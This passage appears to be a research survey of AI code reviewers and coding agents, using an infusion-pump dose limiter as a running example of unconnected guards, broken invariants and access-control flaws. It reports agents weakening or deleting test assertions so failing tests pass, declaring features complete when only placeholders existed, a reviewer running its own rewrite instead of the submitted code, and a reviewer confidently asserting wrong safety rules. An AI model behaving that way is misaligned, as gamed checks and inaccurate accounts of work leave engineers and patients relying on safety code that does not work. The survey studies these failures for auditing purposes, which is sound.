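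Some models reviewed code more accurately when asked for the reason before the verdict. When the verdict came first, 15 responses gave explanations that contradicted it. Gemma 4, for instance, marked a module correct and then explained that the module computed the wrong logical operation. When GPT-4.1 was told to give the reason first and trace the logic step by step, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. The order mattered more than the instruction to trace the logic, which didn't help when the verdict still came first.

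Asking the same model again was much less useful. Three commercial models each reviewed the modules five times, and at least 93% of the verdicts were unanimous, so a majority vote could not improve them. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, they got 20 identical verdicts.

### Correct code that reviewers reject

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) mainly found false alarms, where models rejected correct code. They gave five models short Python functions, each with a written requirement, and asked whether the function met it. The set included correct functions and buggy versions of them. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct functions when asked only for a yes or no, and 73% when also asked to explain its answer and propose a fix.

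In nearly half of these false alarms, the models claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the models had made up, and 13% were claims of an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to". Complaints about style were rare. This makes the false alarms slower to dismiss, because an engineer can reject a remark about naming at a glance but has to work through a claim about logic.

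*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the experiment with six newer models. Under the original scoring method, the newer reviewers rejected 20.3% of the correct functions when they had to provide explanations and fixes, compared with an average of 60.7% for the original five. The models, their settings and how the researcher accessed them all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to better models.

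The replication also found mislabeled functions in MBPP, one of the three benchmarks. The released test files defined their checks but never ran them, so every function that loaded without an error "passed", including 252 buggy ones. The benchmark's 533 pairs covered only 91 distinct tasks, so a single mislabeled function could count against a reviewer several times.

The audit used better tests to remove many of the benchmark's incorrect labels, but 79 programs it had passed as correct turned out to have real defects. In one batch of 39 such programs, a reviewer had rejected the program and named the actual defect in 29 cases, but the benchmark had scored those rejections as mistakes.

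| Labels used in the replication | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| After the first audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After removing programs with newly confirmed defects | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last row may be slightly too favorable, because the search for hidden defects concentrated on programs that a reviewer had rejected. The false alarm rate also depends on what counts as a defect. In 22 of the 39 cases, the program failed only at a numeric limit, for example when a number grew too large for the computer to store. If all the programs with such faults count as correct, the false alarm rate for the longer reviews is 8.7% instead of 5.9%. An auditor of a medical pump should probably want to see all of these findings, though a team working on a shopping site might reasonably ignore them.

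The six reviewers accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. When they rejected one, their proposed fix passed the task's tests 93% of the time. These results are less remarkable than they would be on difficult code, because the functions were short, the requirements were explicit and most of the bugs were artificial.

False alarms waste time, and they can also break working code if an author agent applies every suggestion automatically. When the reviewers rejected a program labeled correct and proposed a fix, 17.5% of the fixes failed the tests or did not run. Imbue (2026), an AI company that has experimented with automatic fixing on Python tasks, recommends telling the fixing agent that it can skip hard findings, and leaving those to people.

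The replication also tried a coding agent as the reviewer. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, was allowed to run Python while it judged 300 HumanEval programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs and rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18%. Running code did little to prevent these false alarms because the agent rarely ran the program it was given. The logs record commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them the agent first rewrote the program and ran only its own version. It ran the original program unchanged just once. Before giving weight to a claim that a reviewer ran the code, an auditor would do well to check which version it ran.

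### Finding problems in real pull requests

A pull request in a large project rarely comes with complete requirements or a correct version of the same code for comparison, so researchers have to get their list of known problems from the project's history. The most convenient source is human reviewers' comments from the time.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests from active open-source projects and tested eight models on 100 of them. The models worked mainly from the diff, and another language model judged whether their comments matched those of human reviewers. According to the results table, the models found between 21% and 31% of the problems the human reviewers had raised, though the abstract gives the lower end as 15%. The models are mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, so current models might do better.

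The 31% measures agreement with human reviewers more than recall. Human reviewers comment on design and naming as well as defects. They also miss defects, and an AI reviewer would get no credit for finding a serious bug that they had missed. The models were also instructed to report only four to six issues per pull request. Kumar did not measure how many of the same problems a second human reviewer would have raised, so the 31% has no human baseline.

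In the same study, all eight models scored worse when the prompt included more than the diff, such as surrounding code and test outlines. OpenAI found that a reviewer does better when it can use the repository and run code. The results appear to conflict, but a difference in setup may explain them. Kumar's models received a fixed selection of extracts and could not request anything else, while OpenAI's reviewer could search for what it needed. Extra material may help when it is what the reviewer is already looking for and distract it otherwise, which would also fit GitHub's trouble with reviewers that browsed too widely.

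*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026) turns human review comments into tests that fail on the original change, to avoid relying on a language model's opinion of whether two comments match. An AI reviewer comments on the change, a separate coding agent revises the code according to those comments, and the test then runs on the result. Four tools, including the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, solved only about 40% of the tests between them.

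Tests are a better way to judge whether an AI reviewer caught a defect than comparing its wording with a human reviewer's. In one example, a human reviewer pointed out that a function would crash on a badly formed input, and Codex reported the same crash in different words. The two comments scored zero on BLEU-4, a common measure of overlapping phrases, but Codex's comment led to a revision that passed the test.

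The benchmark can count a review as a failure even when the reviewer notices the defect. In one case, a new database field allowed text of up to 200 characters, and a human reviewer asked for a field with no limit. Claude Code noticed that the limit was too short but suggested raising it to 400 characters or documenting the constraint. The revised code failed the test, which required an unlimited field. Claude Code's review identified the problem but only partly addressed it, and it counts as a failure because the benchmark tests the code after a coding agent has acted on the comment.

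### Bugs that people discovered later

Bugs found after a merge are a harder and more relevant test, because human reviewers missed them. For *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started from known bug fixes and traced the faulty lines back to the pull requests that introduced them. They kept only bugs that a language model judged a careful reviewer could have found, and manually checked a subset of 174.

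They then tested two approaches. In the simple one, the model read the diff and description once and wrote its comments. In the other, the model also went back over its review to look for bugs it had missed.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments that named the known bug | Comments that were noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27% | 3.6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2, repeated search | 33% | 5.1% | 34% |
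| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18% | 3.5% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated search | 28% | 3.2% | 52% |

With GPT-5.2, the second approach found about 57 of the 174 bugs instead of 47, but it doubled the share of comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial. An ordinary team might reject that trade-off, but safety auditors should usually accept it. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the same instruction produced more of these unhelpful comments than useful ones. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the model had difficulty concluding that there was nothing left to find.

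The precision in the third column is very low partly because the collection has only one known bug per pull request, while GPT-5.2 wrote seven or eight comments on each in its single pass. A comment that correctly described a different problem counted against precision, even though the judge, also a language model, rated most of the comments useful.

Recall was highest for severe bugs, but no configuration found any of the memory bugs, which often show up only while a program runs. These reviewers could not run the code or open other files, which probably limited what they found. Sashiko, the Linux kernel reviewer, found just over half of the bugs in a similar test on a different codebase.

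### Comparing the ground truths

The studies' headline figures differ partly because each study uses a different ground truth, the standard for what counts as a defect.

| How the researchers knew about the problems | Study | Share missed or let through | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| They or others planted them | *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* | About 1% | Planted bugs tend to be easier to spot |
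| The code failed an ordinary simulation test | Mahmud | At most 3.5% for 11 of 12 models | Testing alone would have caught these bugs |
| The code passed ordinary tests and failed stronger ones | Shen and colleagues | 45–78% | The stronger tests may ask too much |
| Someone fixed them later | Pereira and colleagues | 67–82% | Bugs that nobody has noticed yet are absent |
| Human reviewers commented on them | Kumar | 69–79% | Comments include preferences and omit what people missed |
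| Tests reproduce the human comments | Zhang and colleagues | About 60%, for four tools together | A different repair can count as a miss |

For safety-critical code, the most informative rows are those for stronger tests and later fixes. Both contain defects that had already escaped another check, which is usually true of defects that end up hurting someone. AI reviewers did badly on both. However, none of these collections is about safety. Only one of Kumar's 350 pull requests was a security fix, and Django is very different from the software in a medical device such as an infusion pump.

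Companies that rank their own products can also influence the results by choosing the ground truth. In the database example, a language model acting as judge decided that Claude Code's comment raised the same concern as the human one, but the same comment failed the test. Qodo, which makes an AI reviewer, has published a benchmark that relies on a language-model judge, and a rival could reach a different ranking by scoring the same reviews with tests. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani warns of a related problem with statistics about code review in general. He quotes a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review, but points out that CodeRabbit and Faros, whose research is widely cited, both sell products in this market.

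An organization that audits safety-critical code would learn more by testing the reviewer on its own past defects, mixed with changes it knows to be correct. It would need to check the labels by hand, since bad labels distorted three of the studies above. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer accepts fewer than 1% of defective changes, it would need at least 299 independent defects, even if the reviewer caught every one. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of catching all n defects would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n reaches 299. Few organizations have that many recorded safety defects.

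### What changes when projects adopt AI reviewers

High recall on a benchmark may not lead to better reviews, because people may look less closely once an AI reviewer has commented. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects as the projects moved from human reviewers to language models and then to AI agents. Projects reached decisions faster when AI agents took part, especially when an agent started the review or several joined in. This was true both for projects that adopted AI gradually and for those that adopted agents quickly. However, review quality did not improve.

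The study is observational, so it can't rule out that the projects changed in other ways over the same period. It also covers ordinary open-source work, where a faster decision of the same quality is a benefit. In a safety-critical project, people might have used the time saved to look for defects the AI reviewer missed.

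## Safety code that is written but not connected

A change can leave people unprotected even when every line in it is correct, because the defect is a missing line. In the pump example, the agent routed the continuous infusion through the dose limiter but not the doses requested with the patient's button. An agent may also write a guard that nothing calls, an alarm handler that it never registers with the software that raises alarms, or a setting that the program reads and stores but never uses.

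Unconnected safety code is hard to spot in a diff because the line that would connect it usually belongs in a file the change doesn't touch. The reviewer sees a complete component and has to work out which other file should have changed.

Tests of the new component pass because each test calls the component directly, which the product never does. The pump agent's tests would pass even if neither of the pump's modes used the limiter. *GameSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on modifications to running games, and many of the failures it found were at the boundary between the new code and the game. According to the paper, tests that call the new functions directly, without loading them into the game, would not detect these errors.

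Some tests check that components are connected by replacing one with a stand-in, called a mock, and asserting that other code calls it. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) examined tests of this kind written by three agents running on DeepSeek models. Missing assertions accounted for more than 44% of the agents' failures in both Java and Python. When a test failed, the agents often made it pass by weakening or deleting the check that one component calls another.

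### Ten Linux utilities rebuilt by agents

For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (September 2026), Shafique, Miller and Heymann used Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, to rebuild ten standard Linux utilities in C. These included grep, which searches text; less, which displays files; and make, which builds programs from source code. The agents worked from the published manuals and could not read or run the originals.

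The process was much more careful than ordinary agent coding. One agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and others designed and wrote the program. A fresh agent then read and ran the code to audit it against the manual and the checklist. It sent the program back for repair until it found nothing missing. Another agent looked for security defects.

The researchers then fuzzed the new programs and the human-written versions, feeding them large amounts of random or mutated input to see if they crashed or hung.

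| Distinct failures found by fuzzing | Human-written versions | Agent-written versions |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |

No agent-written program had more failures than the original, and five had fewer. Both crashes in the agents' programs came from existing libraries they used. Some of the improvement came from better design, such as a limit in `make` on how deeply one definition can refer to another. Some also came from programs doing less, as when the agents' version of the file-transfer program `tnftp` avoided one crash because it ignores non-English characters typed at its prompt.

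Fuzzing counted only crashes and hangs, and an option that does nothing will rarely crash, so the fuzzing results provide little evidence about whether the programs were complete.

The agents repeatedly declared features complete when they had written only a placeholder or part of the feature. The less program parsed and stored eleven options but never used them. The design had correctly called for a scrolling mechanism that several options needed, but the agents never built it. The eleven unused options remained after four rounds of audit and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option had any effect.

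Four audits also failed to catch a missing option in grep, as did the agents' tests and the original project's tests. The most striking case was make, which passed all of the agents' tests and went through more than 20 audits, yet could initially build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps by using make to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. Fixing the gaps took about another week.

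The audits caught many other defects. Shafique and colleagues did not count how many unconnected features the auditor caught and missed, so the study gives no recall rate. But the auditor overlooked eleven useless options four times, even though it had a full manual, a checklist and the ability to run the program, which is more than most AI reviewers get.

### How often agents leave work unconnected

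In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 tasks from a large company's existing codebases. Each task had a full requirements document. The researchers broke these documents down into 750 separate points for experts to audit. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, scored 78 out of 100 on average but fully delivered only 6 of the 43 tasks.

Across eight models, incomplete implementation and missing integration together accounted for 72.0% of the lost credit. Missing integration was the largest category for two of the models. Scores were also lower on tasks where more of the requirements had to be inferred. This may partly explain the missing integration, since a requirements document often doesn't mention the file where a new component has to be registered.

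Agents also leave out connections when they have working code to copy. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code translate 12 features of a business system from Visual Basic 6, a discontinued language, into C#. The old code contained 331 rules and database operations, and the agent failed to reproduce 100 of them. Only six of those failures were bad implementations, and the other 94 were omissions, including 42 in neighboring modules and 10 missing connections to other modules.

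One omission removed a human check. The old system could email the people who had to approve a purchase request and hold the request until they did. The new version saved the request without contacting them, so the request no longer depended on their approval.

In another case, the agent correctly rebuilt a check that no two mobile devices have the same identification number, but the code that creates and updates devices never calls it. One of the researchers counted this as a failure, but a second reviewer, a software engineer, counted the new code as equivalent to the old. Human reviewers can therefore disagree about this kind of defect even when they compare the code rule by rule.

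The missing work can also be in a different repository. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gave agents 120 tasks that each required changes in at least two repositories. The best agent and model combination solved 42.5%. In 48 of its 69 failures, at least one repository passed all its tests for the new behavior while another did not. In 26 failures, the agent did not recognize that a repository needed changes. For example, it treated a request covering the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a library as covering only the Go version. A reviewer who looked only at the Go repository could find nothing wrong.

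Tests of the whole product can miss an unconnected component too. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to build a reusable library for displaying data tables. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run a suite of 222 tests that operated a demonstration app. In five of those runs, the agent wrote parts of the library that the app never called, because it had also written the same behavior directly into the app. These five runs contained 12 unused parts in total, yet each passed 221 or 222 of the tests. The tests were correct, but for these parts they checked the app's own code instead of the library that the agent had been asked to deliver.

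*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), a classification of problems in AI-written code, lists missing event handlers as one type and records 50 cases of code that did not implement everything required. None of these studies reports how often agents leave a safety guard unconnected, and their counts can't be combined into one rate because they use different units. Newer models may do better, but the problem appears in enough different kinds of work that an auditor should look for it every time.

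### Tracing every path to the motor

A call graph shows which functions in a program can call which others. The simplest check it allows is whether anything other than a test calls the new component. That would expose the unused library code that Ma and colleagues found, but the pump's limiter would pass because the continuous infusion code calls it.

A stricter test is whether the guard dominates the action, meaning that every path from an entry point to the action passes through the guard. An entry point is a place where an outside event, such as a button press or a network request, can trigger the program's code. A reviewer can check for dominance by removing the guard from the graph and seeing whether any entry point can still reach the action.

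The pump has these two paths:

```
clinician's program → continuous_infusion → limiter.allow → motor.deliver
patient's button    → on_demand_dose ─────────────────────→ motor.deliver
```

Removing `limiter.allow` breaks the first path but not the second. The limiter therefore does not dominate the motor, and the button can deliver a dose that the limiter never checks.

The test needs both a call graph and the control flow inside each function, meaning the orders in which its steps can run. The function for the continuous infusion calls both the limiter and the motor, but a call graph alone doesn't show which call comes first.

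The agent could fix the bypass by calling the limiter in the button's function. Putting the check inside `motor.deliver` would be safer, because it would also cover any mode added later that uses `motor.deliver`.

A safety check must dominate the action it guards, but that alone is not enough. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) applies a similar rule to web applications that let users read or change stored records. The program must check the user's authority on every path before the access takes effect. The check must also apply to the right record, be strong enough, and end the request if it fails.

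The pump's limiter could fail in similar ways. The code could call the limiter, ignore the amount it allows, and deliver the full dose. Or each mode could have its own limiter with its own total, so a patient could still receive 10 mg in each mode. Both versions would pass the dominance test, as would a version with the original clock-hour error, because dominance shows only that a check runs, not that it is correct.

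### When the code doesn't settle the question

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can test for dominance automatically, but the result is only as good as the graph. Several common programming techniques make the graph uncertain:

- **Dynamic dispatch.** The program chooses which function to call while it is running, for example by looking up a button press in a table of handlers. If the analysis includes every function that the program might choose, it may report bypasses that can't happen. If it leaves out uncertain calls, it may miss a real one.
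- **Configuration.** A settings file may determine which handlers are active, and a tool that reads only the code won't see it. In web applications, the check often sits outside the function that handles the request, in code that a framework runs automatically.
- **Feature flags.** A flag turns part of a program on or off without a change to the code. If the limiter runs only when a flag is on, the graph contains a path around it. The tool may report a bypass even if every pump ships with the flag on.

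An AI reviewer that can search the repository can help with all three, because it can read the handler table, the settings and the framework's documentation. The right search depends on the defect:

| Possible defect | What to search for | Evidence that the code is connected |
|---|---|---|
| A guard that nothing calls | Callers of the guard | A call from the product's own code, not just a test |
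| A handler that nobody registered | The handler table or settings | An entry for the handler in the version that ships |
| An option that the program ignores | Places that read the stored value | Behavior that changes with the value |
| An entry path that skips the guard | Everything that can perform the action | The guard on every path |

A reviewer that says safety code is connected should have to cite the specific link, such as a call, a registry entry or a configuration setting. Liu and colleagues used an AI evaluator that could accept a claim of integration only if it found such a link. When the evaluator used the call graph to select the relevant code, it agreed with human experts 95.2% of the time. When it received the whole diff instead, agreement fell to 87.7%. A different AI judge, which could search the repository freely, agreed with the experts 78.0% of the time.

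These figures cover all kinds of requirements, not just integration. The experts also saw the evaluator's verdicts and evidence while forming their own judgments, which may have raised the agreement. Still, the results suggest that reviewers do better when a tool has already traced the relevant connections. *AACR-Bench* (2026) gives a possible reason. In its case studies, reviewers that followed long chains of calls could get distracted by irrelevant code and report bugs they had not confirmed.

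Asking about each entry path separately may also help. In *WideSWE*, the agent sometimes failed because it left a repository untouched. When it worked on each repository in a separate run, it succeeded in 60% of those cases but used about three times as many model requests overall. Reviewers might benefit in the same way, but the experiment tested only agents writing code. Shafique and colleagues saw a related problem in their security audits of `less`. One round found a resource leak, the next found three more paths with the same leak, and a later round found another. A reviewer that finds one unguarded path should therefore search for others before it finishes.

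Another way to check whether a component is connected is to disable it and see if any tests fail. Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, which confirmed that the app wasn't using the library. In another run, where the app did use the library, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

On the pump, an auditor would have to do this separately for each mode. Disabling the limiter would make its own tests fail, which could make it look fully connected. If the tests that use the button give the same results as before, the auditor needs to find out whether the button bypasses the limiter or no test requests too large a dose.

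### Do AI reviewers notice what is missing?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often AI reviewers catch safety code that is written but not connected. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) found no recent benchmark for impact analysis, the task of working out what else in a system a change affects.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, came closest by testing whether reviewers notice omissions in general. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in Python projects. Of these, 101 were defective, and 76 of those omitted required behavior. In a small test set with nine omissions, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine when shown only the diff, and GPT-4.1 caught 27% when shown the same.

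The researchers also removed a necessary branch of logic from 15 correct changes. GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions, and Llama caught 7%. When the researchers named the missing piece, both models caught all 15. The models could recognize an omission but often missed it unless told what to look for.

When GPT-4.1 reviewed real code changes with unverified notes on what might be missing, it caught 91% of the defective changes but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. If a tool has traced a path around a guard, that path should be more useful than such notes, because the reviewer can check each step.

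The models in these tests were older and relatively weak, and they judged only the material the researchers gave them. Most of the omissions were missing logic rather than finished components that nothing calls. We therefore can't infer from these results how often a current reviewer with repository search would notice that the pump's button bypasses the limiter.

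## Broken invariants and unstated rules

The clock-hour error would remain even if the limiter were connected to both of the pump's modes. Every call would be in place, but the code wouldn't enforce the rule in the specification. To catch this kind of defect, a reviewer has to know the rule and work out whether any sequence of events can break it.

### Showing that an invariant holds

There is no limit to the number of possible sequences, so nobody can check them one at a time. The standard method is induction, which requires showing two things:

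1. The condition is true in the starting state.
2. Every operation that can alter the relevant state preserves it: if the condition is true before the operation, it is true afterwards.

Together these cover sequences of any length. A condition that meets both requirements is an inductive invariant.

Suppose the agent replaces the limiter's hourly total with a record of each delivery's amount and time, and the limiter deletes each entry once it is 60 minutes old. Let S be the sum of the amounts in the record. When a mode requests mg milligrams, the limiter grants min(mg, 10 − S) and adds that amount to the record. The invariant is S ≤ 10.

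- At the start the record is empty, so S = 0.
- After a delivery, the new sum is S + min(mg, 10 − S), which is at most S + (10 − S) = 10.
- As time passes, the limiter only deletes entries, so S cannot rise.

This argument holds only if no request is negative. A request for −5 mg would put a negative entry in the record, and the limiter would then allow a dose of 15 mg.

S also reflects only what is in the record, so the patient's safety depends on a further invariant, that every delivery from the last 60 minutes is recorded. A button that bypasses the limiter breaks this invariant while S stays well below 10.

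The agent's original limiter has an inductive invariant too, which is that its total never exceeds 10. The total starts at zero, returns to zero each hour, and never grows by more than 10 minus its current value. But two doses are enough to show that this is the wrong invariant:

| Event | Limiter's total (mg) | Delivered in the last 60 minutes (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 10:58, nothing delivered yet | 0 | 0 |
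| 10:59, a mode requests 10 mg | 10 | 10 |
| 11:01, the limiter resets for the new hour | 0 | 10 |
| 11:01, a mode requests 10 mg | 10 | 20 |

A reviewer who checks only that the total stays within 10 will find nothing wrong.

### What the reviewer has to check

The reviewer first has to find the rule, and then every place that writes the record or runs the motor. Many of those places will be outside the diff. Next come the events that a quick reading tends to leave out:

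- The pump runs the motor, then loses power before it writes the record. The delivery is now missing. Writing the record first is safer, because the worst outcome is that the pump counts a dose the patient never received.
- A nurse changes the battery, and the record was only in memory. After the restart S is 0, which satisfies S ≤ 10, but the patient can receive another 10 mg immediately.
- Someone sets the clock forward an hour, and the limiter deletes entries that are only minutes old.
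- Both modes request 6 mg at the same moment, when S is 4. Each reads 4 and grants 6, so the patient's total for the hour reaches 16 mg.

The last of these is an atomicity violation, meaning that something interrupts steps that need to happen as a unit. A data race is a different bug, in which two parts of a program use the same memory without coordinating. The agent could remove the data race by locking each read and write individually, but the overdose would still be possible because one mode could read the record between the other's read and write. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) points out that most data races are harmless and that many concurrency bugs have other causes, particularly atomicity violations. A reviewer that looks only for races is therefore likely to raise false alarms and miss the overdose.

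People and language models are both bad at tracking the many orders in which concurrent operations can run, so it makes sense to give that job to a conventional program. In *CIR+CVN* (2026), a language model turns a written specification into an explicit concurrency model, and a deterministic checker searches it for deadlocks and lost signals. Across nine concurrency patterns and five language models, the system never accepted a concurrency model with a definite bug. This result applies only to the design, and the finished code could still differ from it.

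A reviewer that can't see all the relevant code has to make assumptions about the rest. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) discusses an AI-generated report to the cURL project, which warned that a copying operation could overflow a buffer if nothing checked the length of the input. Whether the report is right depends on code outside the fragment it examined. An AI reviewer should state such assumptions so someone can check them.

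### Where the rule comes from

The rule may be written in a specification, inferable from the code, or recorded nowhere the reviewer can see. The pump's 60-minute limit is written down. If three other modes called the limiter, a reviewer could infer that the button should call it too. But if the hospital's protocol allowed only 8 mg and the agent had typed 10, a reviewer without the protocol could not tell that the dose was wrong.

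Models are fairly good at checking code against rules they are given. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model judging whether submitted programs violated explicit requirements agreed with the majority of human reviewers 85% of the time.

Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers without giving them a written rule in three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug per function, and each reviewer examined every function five times. For comparison, Zietsman ran executable scenarios, which set up a situation, perform an action and check the result against the rule. The scenarios caught all 15 bugs.

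The five bugs in the first experiment were textbook errors, such as an off-by-one mistake in splitting a list into pages and a leap-year calculation that mishandled century years. Claude found all five in every run.

In the second experiment, the code broke rules from insurance, tax, aircraft maintenance, startup investment and bond markets. Zietsman restarted it with neutral function descriptions after noticing that the original ones stated the rules, which gave the reviewer a specification. Claude then caught three of the five bugs in every run, but the code still contained hints, such as a year fixed at 365 days. It caught the investment bug in four runs out of five. It never caught the bond-market bug, a straight-line interpolation where traders use a logarithmic one. In all five runs, it raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

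The third experiment compared four reviewers on five more specialized rules:

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| When the "gas day" starts in energy trading | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Which medical codes can be a principal diagnosis | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
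| Calculating an electricity bill | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

The fuel function had swapped two reserve times, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. In every run, Claude stated that the swapped values were the international rule. This is worse than missing the error, because a person who read it might well stop looking. It would be sensible to make an AI reviewer cite a document for every domain rule it relies on.

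A small clue in the code can also affect whether a reviewer catches a bug. Amazon Q caught the gas-day bug in all five runs when the code contained an unused import that hinted at the answer, but in only two after Zietsman removed the import.

These experiments are far too small to establish detection rates. Five runs of one model on one function are close to one observation, so the table contains about 20 independent results rather than 100. The scenarios' perfect score also means little, since whoever wrote them already knew the bugs. Two of the four reviewers used Anthropic models, and newer models may have been trained on more of these rules. But every rule in the experiments is published somewhere. Zietsman notes that the hardest case would be a rule in an internal policy document, which would not be in any model's training data.

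### Inferring rules about access

The best measurements of how well rules can be inferred from code come from access control, the part of a program that decides who may read or change what. Each application has its own rules, so a function that returns any invoice a user asks for is correct if invoices are shared but seriously flawed if they are private.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find 30 real access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. The system first lists every route, meaning each kind of request the application accepts. An agent then takes one route at a time, writes down what the route ought to guarantee, finds the code that should enforce it, and tries to describe a request that would get past that code.

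The system found 19 of the 30 flaws. Two conventional analyzers, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none. An agent running on the same model, but told only to audit the whole application, found three. It had up to 200 turns per run but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it declared itself finished. The applications had a median of 220 routes, so the agent probably never looked at most of them.

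The system missed 11 flaws. Three were on routes that were not on its list. It examined the routes containing the other eight but did not detect the flaws. A separate model confirmed only 51% of the system's findings.

A faulty check that looks right can be harder to catch than a missing one. *Suspected Until Inspected* describes a flaw in the code that lets users of a business-intelligence platform delete access tokens. The code checks whether users may delete their own tokens, which is always true, and then deletes whichever token is specified in the request. Anyone who learns the identifier of another user's token can therefore delete that token. When the researchers asked a model to find flaws in this code, it reported none. Of the 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities they found in popular applications, 41 involved a check on the wrong object and 40 had no check.

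Their tool, FLINT, lets a model propose where the checks are but clears an access only if a conventional program can verify the check. The researchers compared it with other reviewers on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, all using the same DeepSeek model:

| Reviewer | Flagged the vulnerable version | Flagged the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Model given selected code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
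| Claude Code, with the repository | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex CLI, with the repository | 97.1% | 22.9% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |

The coding agents did better than FLINT here, mostly because FLINT couldn't verify some genuine repairs. On another 41 flaws, though, the agents often warned about something other than the real flaw. Codex flagged 40 of the functions but identified the real flaw in only 23, while FLINT flagged 33 and identified it in 28.

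Ordinary coding agents caught over 90% of these flaws, while Duarte and colleagues' unstructured agent found three out of 30. The two tests used different models, but they also set different tasks. In the paired test, the researchers told the agent which function to examine, whereas the unstructured agent had to choose for itself. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in checking all of the code. A safety audit should have software list every place that can affect an invariant and ask the reviewer for a separate verdict on each.

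Fixing these flaws also requires knowing the rule. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), models working in a single turn repaired 38% of 46 flaws on average, and Claude Code repaired 79%. According to the study, an important next step is inferring the precise intended policy.

### Smart contracts and control software

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Their invariants tend to concern balances, for example that nobody can withdraw more than they own, and thieves have a strong incentive to find ways to break them.

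In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) ran 26 combinations of model and agent software on 120 known vulnerabilities, and the best found 47.5%. They also assembled 22 real attacks that happened after the models' release, so the models could not have seen them in training. The best agent found 65% of the flaws behind these attacks. The six that all or nearly all agents caught followed well-known patterns, such as a missing access check. The scores don't count false alarms.

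Those tests took place in February and March 2026, so current models probably do better. Written domain knowledge also helps. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 packages of auditing instructions. The largest gain was a 22.8% higher detection score for Codex with GPT-5.5.

For software that controls machines, the closest work relies more on conventional checkers than on AI reviewers. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) looks for sabotage in industrial controllers. The sabotage passes normal tests because it stays dormant until triggered, but it must eventually break a safety or integrity rule, so an existing safety checker can find it. The checker uses k-induction, which assumes that the invariant held for the last k steps rather than just one, so it can prove some conditions that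 ordinary induction can't.

A checker can only report violations of the rules it is given. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) checked control code written by a language model. A solver proved that the code met some safety rules for all valid inputs, and random testing of the other 17 rules found no failures. But no rule required the controller to make progress, and the study describes a failure that only such a rule would have caught.

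### How agents break rules and remove guards

Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, sorted failed attempts at fixing Python bugs into categories. Two are especially relevant to safety:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Broken contracts and invariants | Splitting an all-or-nothing update into separate writes; reordering a multiplication where the order matters; changing a default that other code relies on |
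| Removed or reversed guards | Deleting the check that an account is active; dropping validation; inverting a critical condition |

Most of the failed fixes came from small, older models, and a language model sorted the fixes into categories. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often current agents make these mistakes.

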